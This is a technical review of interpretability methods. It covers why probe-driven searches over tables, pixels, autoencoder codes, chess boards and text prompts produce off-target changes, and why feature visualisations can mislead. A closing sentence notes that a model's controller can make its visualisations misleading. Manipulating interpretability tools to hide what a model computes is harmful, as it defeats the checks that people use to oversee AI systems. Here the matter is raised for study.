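Hammersborg and Strümke attribute the extra rooms to entanglement in the network. They suggest that it may be better to treat rooms, bedrooms and occupants together, even though an ordinary probing test would indicate that the network represents the ratio.

Of the five samples, rooms rose sharply in samples 1 and 2 but hardly changed in samples 4 and 5. If the network were linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere, and the features would change in the same proportions in every row. The probe's output must therefore depend much more strongly on rooms near some samples than near others, a difference that an average over the table would not show.

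The changes also give a rough idea of what another penalty would have done. In sample 1, rooms changed about six times as much as bedrooms, which suggests that the output was about six times as sensitive to rooms as to bedrooms along the path. An L1 penalty would probably have changed only rooms in that sample and left the ratio unchanged. In samples 4 and 5, it would probably have changed only occupants, with no off-target change.

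For comparison, a search could maximise the concept function directly. If a group has one bedroom and three occupants per household, and the target is to double the ratio of bedrooms to occupants from 1/3 to 2/3, the shortest change adds 0.69 bedrooms and removes 0.46 occupants. Rooms don't change, because the ratio doesn't depend on them.

The extra rooms could come from the probe. A network can predict house values without calculating bedrooms per occupant, so the probe may have to approximate the ratio from activations that respond to other things. Homes with more bedrooms usually have more rooms, so an activation that responds to rooms can help the probe, much as one that responds to roads can help a probe for cars. The search may also contribute, because its penalty is the same for a one-unit change in any feature and doesn't discourage unusual combinations. Since a bedroom is itself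 a room, some increase in rooms would be realistic even though the concept function doesn't depend on the number of rooms.

The size of the changes is another reason for caution. With a weight of 1, the change to sample 5 adds about 17.5 to the objective. To offset this, the change must bring the probe's output at least 17.5 closer to the target. Homes rarely have close to 17 bedrooms per occupant, so either the probe's output is on a different scale, the target was extreme, or the search finished with a worse objective than it started with.

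The data were normalised, but the paper does not give the units. If one unit is a standard deviation, the search lowered sample 5's occupancy by 17.5 standard deviations. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, four of the five samples left that range. If the values are in the original units, sample 5's occupancy fell by more than 17 people per household. In each case, at least some of the searches probably ended far from the data used to train the network and probe, where neither is reliable.

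The units also affect the last column of the table. If a unit of rooms counted for only a tenth as much, the unrelated share in sample 1 would fall from 97% to 25%. The shares show how much the samples differ, but they don't measure how entangled the network is.

### Why a search over pixels finds faint noise

Images make the problem worse because they have many inputs. If *n* pixel values each have a gradient of size γ, the L2 solution raises the output by Δ by changing each value by Δ/(*n*γ). A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each has a gradient of 0.01, raising the output by 2 requires changing each value by only 0.0013 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about a third of one step between the usual 256 brightness levels, so a person would not see it.

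This is consistent with the faint noise that led Hammersborg and Strümke to stop searching over pixels. They attribute this noise to the difference in size between an image and the layer that the probe reads. An L1 penalty would not have produced a recognisable object either, because a pixel value can rise by at most 1, so the search in this example would completely change about 200 scattered values.

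The noise is a valid solution because the probe's output is high for the noisy image. Hammersborg and Strümke reject it because it shows little about how the network represents the concept in ordinary images. That is a reasonable aim, but a cleaner picture leaves out something the network and probe respond to.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compare this kind of noise to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a network to make mistakes. The random rotations and crops in their search help reduce the noise, because a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions loses much of its effect when the image shifts, whereas a wheel or an ear usually remains recognisable.

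### What an autoencoder removes and adds

Hammersborg and Strümke's solution was to search over the code of an autoencoder. If a small change **h** in the code changes the pixels by *A***h**, the pixel gradient **g** becomes *A*ᵀ**g** when it reaches the code, and a step along it changes the pixels by *AA*ᵀ**g**. The autoencoder therefore replaces the pixel gradient with a change that the decoder can produce.

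Suppose the code has 32 numbers, and changing any one of them by one unit moves the image one unit in pixel space, in a direction perpendicular to the others. A random noise gradient over 784 pixels then keeps only about 32/784, or 4%, of its squared length, because the decoder can't change the image in the remaining directions.

The same restriction can also change unrelated features. Suppose one number in the code closes the loop of a handwritten digit and also thickens its strokes by half as much. A perfect probe for the loop would have a pixel gradient of (1, 0), where the first coordinate is the loop and the second is thickness. The decoder turns this into a change proportional to (1, 0.5), so the strokes get thicker even though neither the network nor the probe links thickness to the loop.

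The image version of the distance penalty compares the decoded result with the original image. An autoencoder rarely reconstructs an image exactly, so some of the visible difference would appear even if the search did not change the code. *FeatInv* (2025), a method for turning activations back into images, avoids a similar problem by generating one image from the original activations and another from the edited ones, using the same random seed. Comparing the two generated images removes most of the differences that come from the generator alone.

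In the "loopiness" experiment, the digits 0, 6, 8 and 9 count as having a closed loop. The search succeeded for every sample Hammersborg and Strümke show, but most results looked very different from the original images. These large changes may be on-target, because a 2 drawn with a loop at its base still counts as loop-free under this definition, so the concept function can change only if the 2 becomes a different digit. Changes in slant or stroke thickness would be off-target, but the paper doesn't measure them.

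In the clothing experiment, the concept was the lightness of a garment, which depends on how many of its pixels exceed a brightness threshold. The searches succeeded here too, but when Hammersborg and Strümke repeated the search on one garment with λ₁ = 1 and with λ₂, the weight on the distance penalty, set to 0.1, 0.75 and 5.0, they described the three results as "wildly different". Because the network, probe and starting image were the same each time, the differences must come from λ₂, barring random variation between runs.

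In a linear system, the all-or-nothing rule means that changing λ₂ could switch the search on or off, but could not produce three different pictures. The decoder and classifier must therefore bend the search path enough for the weight to affect where it ends. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest generating many pictures with different weights, which takes little compute. If a feature appears in all of them, the weight is unlikely to be responsible, although the decoder still could be.

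### Priors learned from photographs

Newer methods often replace the small autoencoder with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. It acts as an image prior because the images it generates tend to resemble its training data.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a formula for how the prior combines with the feature being visualised. Let *p*(*x*) be how likely image *x* is under the prior, and *s*(*x*) how strongly it activates the feature. Their method aims to draw images from

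$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)},$$

where β sets the strength of the feature's influence. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to the prior.

A small calculation shows how this can add off-target changes. Let *p* be a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, and let *s*(*x*) = **g** · *x*. The average of *q* is then

$$\beta\,\Sigma\,\mathbf{g}.$$

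Suppose the readout depends only on the concept *c*, so **g** = (1, 0), but in the prior's training images *c* has a correlation of 0.9 with an unrelated feature *n*, and both have variance 1. The generated images then change *n* by 0.9 for every unit of *c*. Similarly, if boats usually appear on water in the prior's training data, a generated picture of a boat will probably include water even if the network and probe don't respond to it. The water makes the picture more realistic without providing evidence about the network.

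Zhou and colleagues tested their method on features from DINOv3, a large vision model, and compared it with one that optimises pixels directly and one that adjusts a text prompt for a diffusion model. Over 100 random features, the three methods reached similar average activations (16.2 for theirs, 16.5 for pixels and 15.3 for prompts). But the pictures looked different, and people rated how clearly they showed a shared concept at about 2.9 out of 4 for the new method and about 2 for the others. Pictures with similar activations can therefore differ a lot depending on the method used to make them.

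Zhou's group also replaced the diffusion model trained on varied ImageNet photographs with one trained only on faces. One automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another barely changed. These measures don't show which objects the face model added, so they are only indirect evidence of off-target content. The group nevertheless concludes that the pictures should be understood relative to the chosen prior.

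Even with the same prior, the strength of the search can change what a feature appears to mean. At low activation, one DINOv3 feature produced green surfaces with lines like those on a tennis court. At high activation, the images consistently contained a tennis ball, and the surroundings varied more. A researcher who looked only at the maximised images might miss the court. In another test, steering the images towards a text description of a shark changed their content markedly, even though the group kept the feature's activation between 16 and 18.

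A prior can also be too narrow to express the feature. *DEXTER* (2025) describes a method that searches for text prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion, so it can reach only images that the generator produces from those prompts. When Zhou and colleagues tried this method on one DINOv3 feature, its best result had an activation of 1.4, compared with about 15 for the other methods. The method was designed to explain classifiers as well as individual units, so this failure may not apply to features that are easier to name.

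The starting image can have a similar influence. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises features inside a diffusion model by starting from an image that the feature has already steered. Anything else in that image may remain in the result.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses no generator and instead adjusts an image until its activations follow the same distribution as those of real reference photographs. On its own, this could copy irrelevant content. For example, many reference photographs for a unit that detects beaks may show grass, because birds often stand on it. VITAL therefore gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit's response. This should reduce the grass, but the picture now depends on the choice of photographs and on the method for measuring contributions.

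### When a realistic generator is not enough

A search using a generator can still find noise-like solutions. In *SCE-LITE-HQ*, Zeid and Bender (2026) searched the code of Stable Diffusion 3 for changes that would alter a classifier's decision about blond hair, penalising both the L1 and L2 distance from the original code. They also trained a smoother copy of the classifier and checked whether successful changes altered its decision too. When the search used gradients from the original classifier, only 44.4% did. The rest probably relied on details specific to the original classifier.

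Using gradients from a smooth copy raised this to 86.7%. The comparison favours that method because the copies used for the search and the check were trained similarly. But averaging the original classifier's gradients over noisy versions of the image raised the figure to 80.0% without using the copy in the search, so most of the improvement seems to come from smoother gradients. However, a picture made with the copy's gradients partly reflects the copy, and may leave out noise that affects the original classifier.

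Entangled changes can also occur with a good generator. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, studied a blond-hair classifier trained on celebrity photographs in which people with blond hair were often female and often wore make-up. Moving an image's code straight across the classifier's decision boundary changed hair colour, make-up and apparent gender together. This move is the L2 solution again, since the shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it.

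Their alternative changes the code along one direction at a time and then decodes it with a diffusion model. In a test with photographs of railway cars, they counted an edit only if the decoded image changed the classifier's decision and the intended component had moved. The images also showed that a direction an automatic method had named "tracks" represented a central view along a receding track rather than rails in general. Changing one direction at a time makes the edits easier to interpret, but the researcher must still choose a set of directions, and the decoder must still fill in the pixels.

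### Networks trained to resist small changes

Changing the network can also remove the noise, without a generator. Adversarial training trains a network on inputs with small, deliberately harmful changes so that it learns to resist them. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, did this for CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as comparable lists of numbers. They then adjusted a plain grey image to make its representation match that of a photograph. The robust version of CLIP produced a picture with the right content, while the ordinary version produced only noise.

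The training also kept the robust model's representations close to the original model's. Two networks can therefore represent ordinary photographs similarly but give completely different results in a search, because they respond differently to the unusual images along the search path. A clear picture from the robust model is good evidence about that model, but it doesn't show what the original model has learned.

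The cheapest-change calculation helps to explain why adversarial training has this effect. If an attacker may change every input by up to ε, the largest possible rise in a linear output is

$$\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|.$$

In the example with 784 unrelated inputs, those inputs contribute 78.4 of the total sum of 79.4. Training against this attacker penalises the sum, which discourages a network from depending slightly on many inputs. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proved a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer, using a training objective closely related to adversarial training.

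They also measured the effect in much deeper image classifiers. Training against larger changes gave sparser gradients, meaning that more pixels had little or no effect on the output. If the 784 unrelated gradients in the example fell from 0.1 to 0.01, their share of the squared change under an L2 penalty would drop from 89% to 7%. But the remaining inputs don't necessarily belong to the concept. The measurements were also of the classifiers' own outputs, so a probe on a middle layer may have a less sparse gradient.

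Lunk and colleagues also found that a second measure, Hoyer sparsity, increased, but not when they instead limited the L2 length of the attacker's change. Networks trained with the L2 limit can also produce recognisable images, so sparsity can't be the only explanation. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) used such a robust network to look for images that differed as much as possible from a reference image while still strongly activating the same class unit. When the search maximised the difference in pixels, people recognised the class more easily in the robust network's images than in an ordinary network's. When it maximised the difference in a deep layer, the robust network's images became harder to recognise and the ordinary network's easier, so the robust network's advantage shrank.

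## Unrelated pieces in chess positions and other discrete inputs

Hammersborg and Strümke suspected that unrelated pieces appeared and disappeared in their chess positions because the input is discrete. A search can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but it can only add or remove a whole chess piece. This explanation is plausible, but three other causes would produce similar positions.

### Searching over whole pieces

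The network plays Los Alamos chess, a variant with a 6 × 6 board and no bishops. Hammersborg and Strümke trained it for 400 rounds, each with 500 games of self-play. To change a position, the search uses two masks made of zeros and ones. The mask *s*⁻ marks pieces to remove, and *s*⁺ marks empty squares to fill and the piece to put on each:

$$s\odot s^*=(s-s^-)+s^+.$$

Gradient descent works in small steps, so a hidden number controls each mask entry. The entry is 1 if the number is above a threshold and 0 if it is below. This threshold function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would block the gradient. Binarised layers usually avoid this with a straight-through estimator, which treats the slope as 1 when passing the gradient back. The hidden numbers then change gradually, and a piece appears or vanishes when its number crosses the threshold.

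The distance penalty is

$$\mathrm{dist}(s,s^*)=c(s\odot s^*)+\|s^+\|_1+\|s^-\|_1.$$

Here *c* is the output of another network, which Hammersborg and Strümke trained to tell legal positions from illegal ones. The other two terms count the added and removed pieces.

The search raised the queen-threat probe's output in three of the four positions the paper shows. It failed more often in chess than with tables or images. Most of the examples also had changes with no apparent bearing on the queen. In one, the search removed White's leftmost rook and Black's leftmost knight. The paper doesn't report how often the search succeeded or made unrelated changes.

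It is also unclear whose queen is threatened in the search. The text describes a threat to the queen of the player to move, but the figure caption describes a threat to the opponent's queen, which matches the concept in the earlier probing study. This matters because a white rook might attack the queen under one definition and shield it under the other.

We can test whether removing a piece was necessary for the threat by putting it back and recomputing the concept function. If the function still equals 1, the removal was unnecessary. This test is better than judging relevance by distance from the queen, because removing a distant piece can also matter. For example, if a black knight far from the queen gives check, White must deal with the check and may be unable to take the queen, so removing that knight can be relevant.

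### How discreteness could add pieces

Suppose a rook and a queen stand on the same file with two pawns between them. Let *b*₁ and *b*₂ equal 1 while the pawns are there and 0 once they are gone. The rook threatens the queen only if both are gone:

$$t=(1-b_1)(1-b_2).$$

The slope of *t* with respect to *b*₁ is −(1 − *b*₂), which is zero while the other pawn is in place. The same holds for *b*₂. Removing both pawns would create the threat, but the gradient doesn't show this. If an unrelated piece has even a slight effect on the probe, the gradient for that piece is larger, and the search may remove it first.

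A search can also make more edits than it needs. Suppose the threshold is 0 and the hidden numbers for a useful removal and an unrelated one both start at −0.3. If each step raises the first by 0.2 and the second by 0.16, both cross the threshold on the second step, even if the useful removal alone would have been enough. The penalty on edits should eventually bring the unrelated piece back, unless the search stops as soon as the probe's output is high.

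A perfect search would make an extra edit only if the edit lowered the objective. Let Δ*P* be the resulting rise in the probe's output towards its target and Δ*c* the fall in the legality network's output. Since one edit adds λ₂ to the objective, it is worth making only if

$$\lambda_1\,\Delta P+\lambda_2\,\Delta c>\lambda_2.$$

If *c* lies between 0 and 1, as a classifier's output usually does, Δ*c* can't exceed 1. Better legality can then offset the penalty for at most one extra edit, so a perfect search would add the edit only if it also raised the probe's output. The paper doesn't give the range of *c* or the weights used for chess, so this limit may not apply to the experiment.

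### Other explanations for the extra pieces

The legality classifier may cause some of the extra edits. If White has two rooks and all six pawns, it can't have a third rook, because no pawn has been promoted. Adding a rook beside the queen then requires removing another rook or a pawn, so a rook missing from its original square could have been moved beside the queen. A trained classifier may also misclassify unusual positions as illegal and favour edits that make the board look more ordinary.

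The probe may have learned features that accompany threats in its training positions, as the car probe learned roads. For example, threats to the queen might be more common when fewer pieces are left. The probe could easily use such a feature, since probes could detect material advantage in this network even before the network was trained.

Finally, the network may represent threats in context. A knight that guards the queen doesn't prevent the opponent from capturing the queen, but it lets the queen's side recapture. If the layer represents how profitable the capture is, removing the knight could raise the probe's output without changing the value of the concept function.

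Putting the extra piece back would help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Effect on the probe's output | Effect on the legality score | Pattern across searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discreteness defeats the search | Little or none | Little or none | New starting values lead to different extra edits |
| Legality classifier | Little or none | Gets worse | Some extra edits disappear when exact rules replace the classifier |
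| Correlated features in the training data | Falls | No consistent effect | The same kinds of edit recur in many positions |
| Threats represented in context | Falls | No consistent effect | The edits depend on the position, such as which pieces guard the queen |

The last two explanations are the hardest to tell apart, because the probe responds to the extra piece in both. Training a new probe on positions where piece counts don't predict threats would help distinguish them. More than one explanation may apply to the same position.

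### Scoring every small edit

The check proposed here would involve trying every edit of one or two pieces, which is feasible because the board is small and would not require gradients. Hammersborg and Strümke did not run this check.

Take a position with 16 pieces and 20 empty squares. The two kings must stay, which leaves 14 removable pieces. A search can add a pawn, knight, rook or queen of either colour, so there are eight kinds of piece to place. This gives 20 × 8 + 14 = 174 single edits. The number of pairs is

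$$\binom{20}{2}\cdot 8^2+(20\cdot 8)\cdot 14+\binom{14}{2}=14{,}491.$$

Scoring all the pairs would take about 3% as many runs as fitting and testing the probe, which required running 500,000 positions through the network. Even if the search could also add bishops, there would be only 214 single edits and 21,891 pairs.

The check has four steps:

1. Generate every edit of one or two pieces, and discard results that break the rules, such as a pawn on the last rank.
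2. Run the remaining positions through the network and the probe, and compute the concept function for each.
3. Find the smallest edits that raise the probe's output above a chosen level, such as 0.9.
4. Put back or take away each changed piece in turn, and see whether the concept function changes.

An edit is clean if it creates the threat and undoing any part of it removes the threat. If the smallest successful edit is clean but the gradient search returned extra pieces, the search caused the problem. If all the smallest successful edits include an unrelated piece, the cause must be the probe or the layer, and a better search wouldn't help. Some edits might raise the probe's output above 0.9 without creating a threat, which would show that the output no longer tracked the concept.

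Repeating the check with the trained legality classifier instead of the rules would isolate the classifier's effect. Running the check on the position where the gradient search failed would show whether the search missed a small edit that works. If no small edit works, the next step is to try edits to three pieces at once, which means 768,844 more edits.

The probe may respond to unrelated pieces even if the chosen edit leaves them alone. Counting edits works like an L1 penalty, so a weak response to a distant knight would not affect which edit is chosen. The scores for all 174 single edits would reveal such a response, because many of those edits leave the concept function unchanged and should ideally leave the probe's output unchanged too.

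### Text prompts have the same problem

Text is also discrete, because a language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and there is no halfway point between two tokens. Exhaustive search is much harder for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 12-token prompt has about 600,000 ways to replace one token and 165 billion ways to replace two.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, searched for prompts of this length that maximise a neuron or a linear direction in the model Pythia-12B. Their method uses the gradient to rank possible replacements, tries a sample of the highest-ranked ones and keeps the best prompts. It also penalises text that the model finds improbable. For random directions at seven layers, the resulting prompts moved the activations further than the best match in 100 million tokens of ordinary text, but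 the ordinary text did slightly better when they considered only reasonably fluent prompts.

Irrelevant-looking tokens were common. For a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example", one of the strongest prompts was "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example". Only the ending is obviously related to the neuron. Unlike the chess search, this method doesn't start from a meaningful input or penalise each change, and it has to fill all 12 token positions.

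Thompson and colleagues also ran the search for this neuron 60 times, with the same objective but different random starting prompts. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. They describe a trap similar to the one with the two pawns on a file. If a word consists of two tokens, replacing either one alone may make the prompt worse, even though replacing both would improve it.

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested how well the gradient predicts the effect of replacing a token. They used directions in Gemma 2 2B found by a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features. Improvements were spread almost evenly across the gradient ranks they sampled, whereas a good guide would have ranked most of them near the top. The largest improvements did come more often from near the top. Runs from the same starting prompt typically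 differed by 20% of the highest activation found in ordinary text.

Their own method runs several independent searches and combines gradient-based replacements with tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It reached higher activations than the gradient method for 70% of 486 features. Three raters, one of them an author, also found its prompts easier to interpret. Penalising improbable text in the gradient method lowered activations and did not noticeably improve the ratings. These results suggest that some of the gibberish came from poor searching, which supports Hammersborg and Strümke's suspicion about chess. The support is indirect, since a 6 × 6 board has far fewer possible edits than a text prompt.

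In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) report the experiment most similar to the queen experiment. They trained a linear probe to recognise a particular kind of context, then used the probe's direction to search for text. The text they found was much closer to the intended context than text from a search that targeted the model's output words. A discrete search can produce on-target text from a probe, at least when the probe is trained on good examples of the target.

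In another of the group's tests, which targeted output words, the search had to edit a story about a healthcare plan so that the model would predict that economists found the plan "rash" instead of "sound". It added "shingles" and "fever", which made the model more likely to predict "rash" in the sense of a skin condition, not a hasty plan.

Other odd tokens may also affect a model's output. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) compares ordinary prompts with garbled ones optimised to have a similar effect. Replacing one token with a marker for an unknown word generally changed the model's output more in the garbled prompts than in the ordinary ones. A chess piece that looks irrelevant could likewise affect the probe's output, so it is worth measuring that output with the piece restored.

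### Hiding pieces instead of editing the board

Removing one pawn can open a file for a rook, expose a king to check and free a pinned piece. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) argue that this makes it difficult to isolate a single piece's contribution by changing the board. They propose restricting the information the network receives instead.

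Hammersborg and Strümke put a masking network in front of a chess network. For each square and kind of piece, the masking network outputs a probability of keeping that information, and a random draw decides whether the chess network receives it. If the mask hides part of the board, the chess network can't use that part directly. They trained the two networks together to reproduce the move probabilities of an existing chess model, with a small penalty on the sum of the keeping probabilities. They call the resulting picture an information importance map.

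But a relevant piece can also have low importance. In a puzzle where White could checkmate in one move, the map gave the black king low importance. Hammersborg and Strümke suspect that the rook beside it made its position predictable, because kings and rooks often stand that way after castling. When they moved the king to a less usual square, its importance rose. In another puzzle, the map gave very low importance to the bishop that should have made the winning move.

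They also acknowledge that the training may encourage the network to disguise information instead of discarding it, and that many training runs were unstable. The map describes a retrained copy of the model and its choice of moves, so it can't directly explain the queen probe on the original network. Hiding a piece gives the copy the same input as an empty square, so the method still removes pieces, but it uses a network that has learned to play with pieces missing.

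### What other chess networks do with concepts

Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, measured how much the chess engine Stockfish relies on each of six concepts. For each one, they retrained the engine's network without positions that contained the concept, and had the retrained version play 9,000 games against the regular one. They used the loss in Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, as the measure of the concept's importance.

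Leaving out positions where only one side had a queen caused a drop of 31.6 points, while leaving out positions with exactly five pawns on dark squares caused a drop of only 1.8. Linear probe accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with importance. This is weak evidence because there were only six concepts, and a standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.96. Having a bishop pair when the opponent has none was almost exactly as easy to decode as having a knight pair when the opponent has none, but leaving out the bishop-pair positions caused a drop of 21.7 points, compared with 10.0 for the knight-pair positions.

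The drop in probe accuracy when the network had never seen the concept in training predicted importance better, with a correlation of 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for small neural networks used as probes. Pálsson and Björnsson note that leaving out positions may also remove other useful concepts, so the Elo loss may not be due entirely to the concept being tested.

*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) suggests that a network can represent a concept differently from the human definition. The study compared Stockfish's network with the engine's older, hand-written formulas using Shapley values, which measure how much each formula adds to a prediction of the network's evaluation, averaged over all combinations of the other formulas. Material scored 0.412, king safety 0.019 and threats 0.004. Probes also showed little agreement between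 the network and the formulas for king safety and threats. But when the two evaluations differed on who was winning, the network seemed better at recognising forks and mating attacks. If the queen network also represents threats differently from the human rule, a probe trained on that rule may respond to pieces that are irrelevant to it.

Some evidence also suggests that chess probes depend on familiar arrangements of pieces. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) probed a large chess transformer for six strategic concepts. The probes were trained on standard chess and tested on Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank at the start of the game. The accuracy of sparse linear probes fell from 84% to 72% for knight outposts, which are strong squares for a knight, and by 4 to 11 percentage points across all six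 concepts.

The group attributes the drop to memorised patterns in the network. The probes could also be responsible, since they were trained only on standard chess. The network also plays much worse at Chess960. The same test would be easy to run on the queen probe, because Hammersborg and Strümke built their chess software to accept any starting position. If the probe became less accurate in games from shuffled starts, familiar arrangements of pieces would be a more likely source of the unrelated edits.

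## Whether the network treats a maximised input like an ordinary one

Positions from shuffled chess openings are unusual, but they still come from games that people play. A search that maximises a probe can produce much more unusual inputs, which nobody would otherwise give the network. Distance penalties and image priors restrict the search, but an input that looks reasonable to a person can still produce very strange activations.

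### Readings outside the ordinary range

Suppose a probe reads a single activation,

$$z=c+0.1\,n+5\max(0,\,n-3),$$

where *c* is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and *n* is an unrelated Gaussian feature with mean 0 and variance 1. The last term is zero unless *n* exceeds 3, which happens for about one ordinary input in 740. If the concept is present in half the inputs, a probe that answers "present" whenever *z* is above 0.5 will be right more than 99.9% of the time.

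A search can raise *c* only to 1, and after that it can only raise *n*. At *n* = 4 the reading is 6.4, and *n* accounts for 5.4 of it. A viewer would recognise the concept in the picture, but most of the reading would come from a term that almost never matters for ordinary inputs.

Real searches do not always reach such extremes. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that synthetic images usually activate their target units in a standard ResNet-50 much more strongly than photographs do. Görgün and colleagues made a tougher comparison with the 50 photographs that most activate each of 90 units inside a ResNet-50. Synthetic images from two older methods activated the unit more strongly than the photograph they were paired with only 31% and 26% of the time, compared with 56% for images from their own VITAL method. But an image that activates its target no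 more than a photograph does may still have unusual effects elsewhere in the network.

### Following the activations layer by layer

Geirhos's group tested this on Inception-V1, an image classifier from the mid-2010s, with a popular visualisation method from 2017. Each unit in the network's last layer stands for one class, so it is clear what its picture should show. The group picked ten classes at random and made ten synthetic images for each. They ran these images and photographs that the network classified correctly through the network, and compared the activations at every layer.

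The comparison used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two images put a layer's activations in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The group rescaled the result at each layer:

$$\text{score}=\frac{r_{\text{syn}}-r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}}-r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

Here *r*_syn is the average correlation between synthetic images and photographs of the same class, *r*_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and *r*_diff the average between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that synthetic images resemble photographs of their class as closely as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 means that they resemble them no more closely than photographs of other classes do.

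The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, then rose in the last third. The rise is not surprising, since the search was maximising a unit in the last layer. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Unfamiliarity alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. The group recalculated the two baselines with new photographs of the same classes, and then with photographs of objects outside the network's classes. In both collections, photographs of the same kind of thing were still much more similar to each other than synthetic images were to their own class, except in the last few layers.

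The low scores in the earliest layers may not mean much. Photographs of the same class are often only slightly more alike there than photographs of different classes, and the score divides by this small difference. The comparison also goes position by position, which lowers the scores of synthetic images that repeat an object across the frame. Low scores in the middle layers are more worrying, because units there respond to textures and parts of objects, which a good picture of a class should share with photographs of it.

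A high score wouldn't be conclusive either. Doubling every activation in a layer leaves the rank correlation unchanged, so the check can miss activations that are far too large. Geirhos and colleagues give another example, in which every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and a unit detects only the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would still mislead a viewer about what that unit detects.

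The check used class units, but the same problem can arise with a concept probe. The search succeeds if the activations at the probe's layer give a high reading, even if the earlier layers produce them differently than they would for a photograph.

### Newer networks and methods

Inception-V1 and the 2017 method are old, and newer methods produce much clearer pictures. Görgün's group made pictures of ImageNet classes from several later networks and ran each picture back through the network it came from. They also classified the pictures with CLIP, a separate model. The table gives the percentage that each model assigned to the intended class, for two of the networks.

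| Images | ResNet50, own network | ResNet50, CLIP | ViT-L-16, own network | ViT-L-16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier (the 2017 method) | 21.3 | 6.7 | 25.3 | 1.7 |
| MACO (2023) | 29.4 | 12.9 | 44.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 | not tested | not tested |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 99.8 | 68.2 |
| Photographs the network classified correctly | – | 69.1 | – | 64.8 |

A network can misclassify a picture made to maximise one of its own classes, because raising the score for that class doesn't keep the other scores down. ResNet50 gave a MACO picture of a Maltese dog a 41% probability of being a silky terrier and a 20% probability of being a coral reef. These methods also optimise small random crops, whereas the test used the whole picture.

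ResNet50 classified all of DeepInversion's pictures correctly, but CLIP recognised fewer than a third of them. A network's own confidence is therefore weak evidence that a picture shows what the network responds to in photographs.

VITAL did well with both models, but it works by matching the activations of 50 real photographs, so the resemblance is partly built in. It would probably do well on the layer-by-layer check for the same reason, but Görgün and colleagues did not run it. Their results for newer networks concern the final classification and the last hidden layer.

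### What a peak leaves out

Even a perfect search would have a more basic limitation, because you can rarely infer a function's values elsewhere from where it peaks. Geirhos and colleagues prove a version of this for network units. Suppose a visualisation gives you the inputs that activate a unit most and least, along with the two activations. Unless the unit's activation never varies, there is another possible unit with the same peak and low point that behaves very differently in between. You can't tell from the visualisation which of the two you have. The only safe prediction for a new input is then the midpoint of the highest and lowest activations, which you could calculate without looking at the pictures.

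The problem arises even with linear functions. Suppose two features *x*₁ and *x*₂ each range from 0 to 1. The functions *x*₁ + 0.01*x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ both peak at (1, 1), so maximising either one raises both features to 1. The first function barely depends on *x*₂, but the maximised input does not show this.

The peaks can have the same height as well. The functions 0.99*x*₁ + 0.01*x*₂ and 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ both run from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1). At (0, 1), the first equals 0.01 and the second equals 0.5. (The proof in *Don't trust your eyes* treats this particular corner as a case where the function can be recovered, but these two functions show that it can't.)

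A distance penalty can restore the missing information. Suppose the search starts at (0, 0) and maximises the probe's output minus λ/2 times the squared distance from that starting point. Each feature then rises to its weight divided by λ, up to a maximum of 1.

| λ | Result for weights (0.99, 0.01) | Result for weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.495, 0.005) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| 0.1 | (1, 0.1) | (1, 1) |
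| 0.01 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The changes stay in proportion to the weights, as in the earlier L2 example, only while the penalty is strong. As it weakens, the features reach their limits one after the other, until the maximised input is the same for each function. A modest target for the output also keeps the changes in proportion. For the first function, the input nearest to (0, 0) with an output of 0.5 is about (0.505, 0.005), but only (1, 1) has an output of 1. Geirhos and colleagues likewise note that regularising the search could make linear functions recoverable.

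Their theorem concerns what a picture can guarantee, and the group leaves open how often trained networks contain units that would mislead someone. Activations in trained networks can change sharply near a peak, though. Tausani and colleagues started from photographs that strongly activated 12 class units in a robust ResNet50. For each unit, they found images that were close to the photograph but silenced the unit, and images that were far from the photograph but activated the unit just as much.

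A feature's peak also gives little indication of how often it is active. For one diffusion-model feature in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, the strongest picture came from a generation step where the feature was active less often than at another step.

Someone who controls a model can also make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary photographs.

### Synthetic images and photographs in human studies

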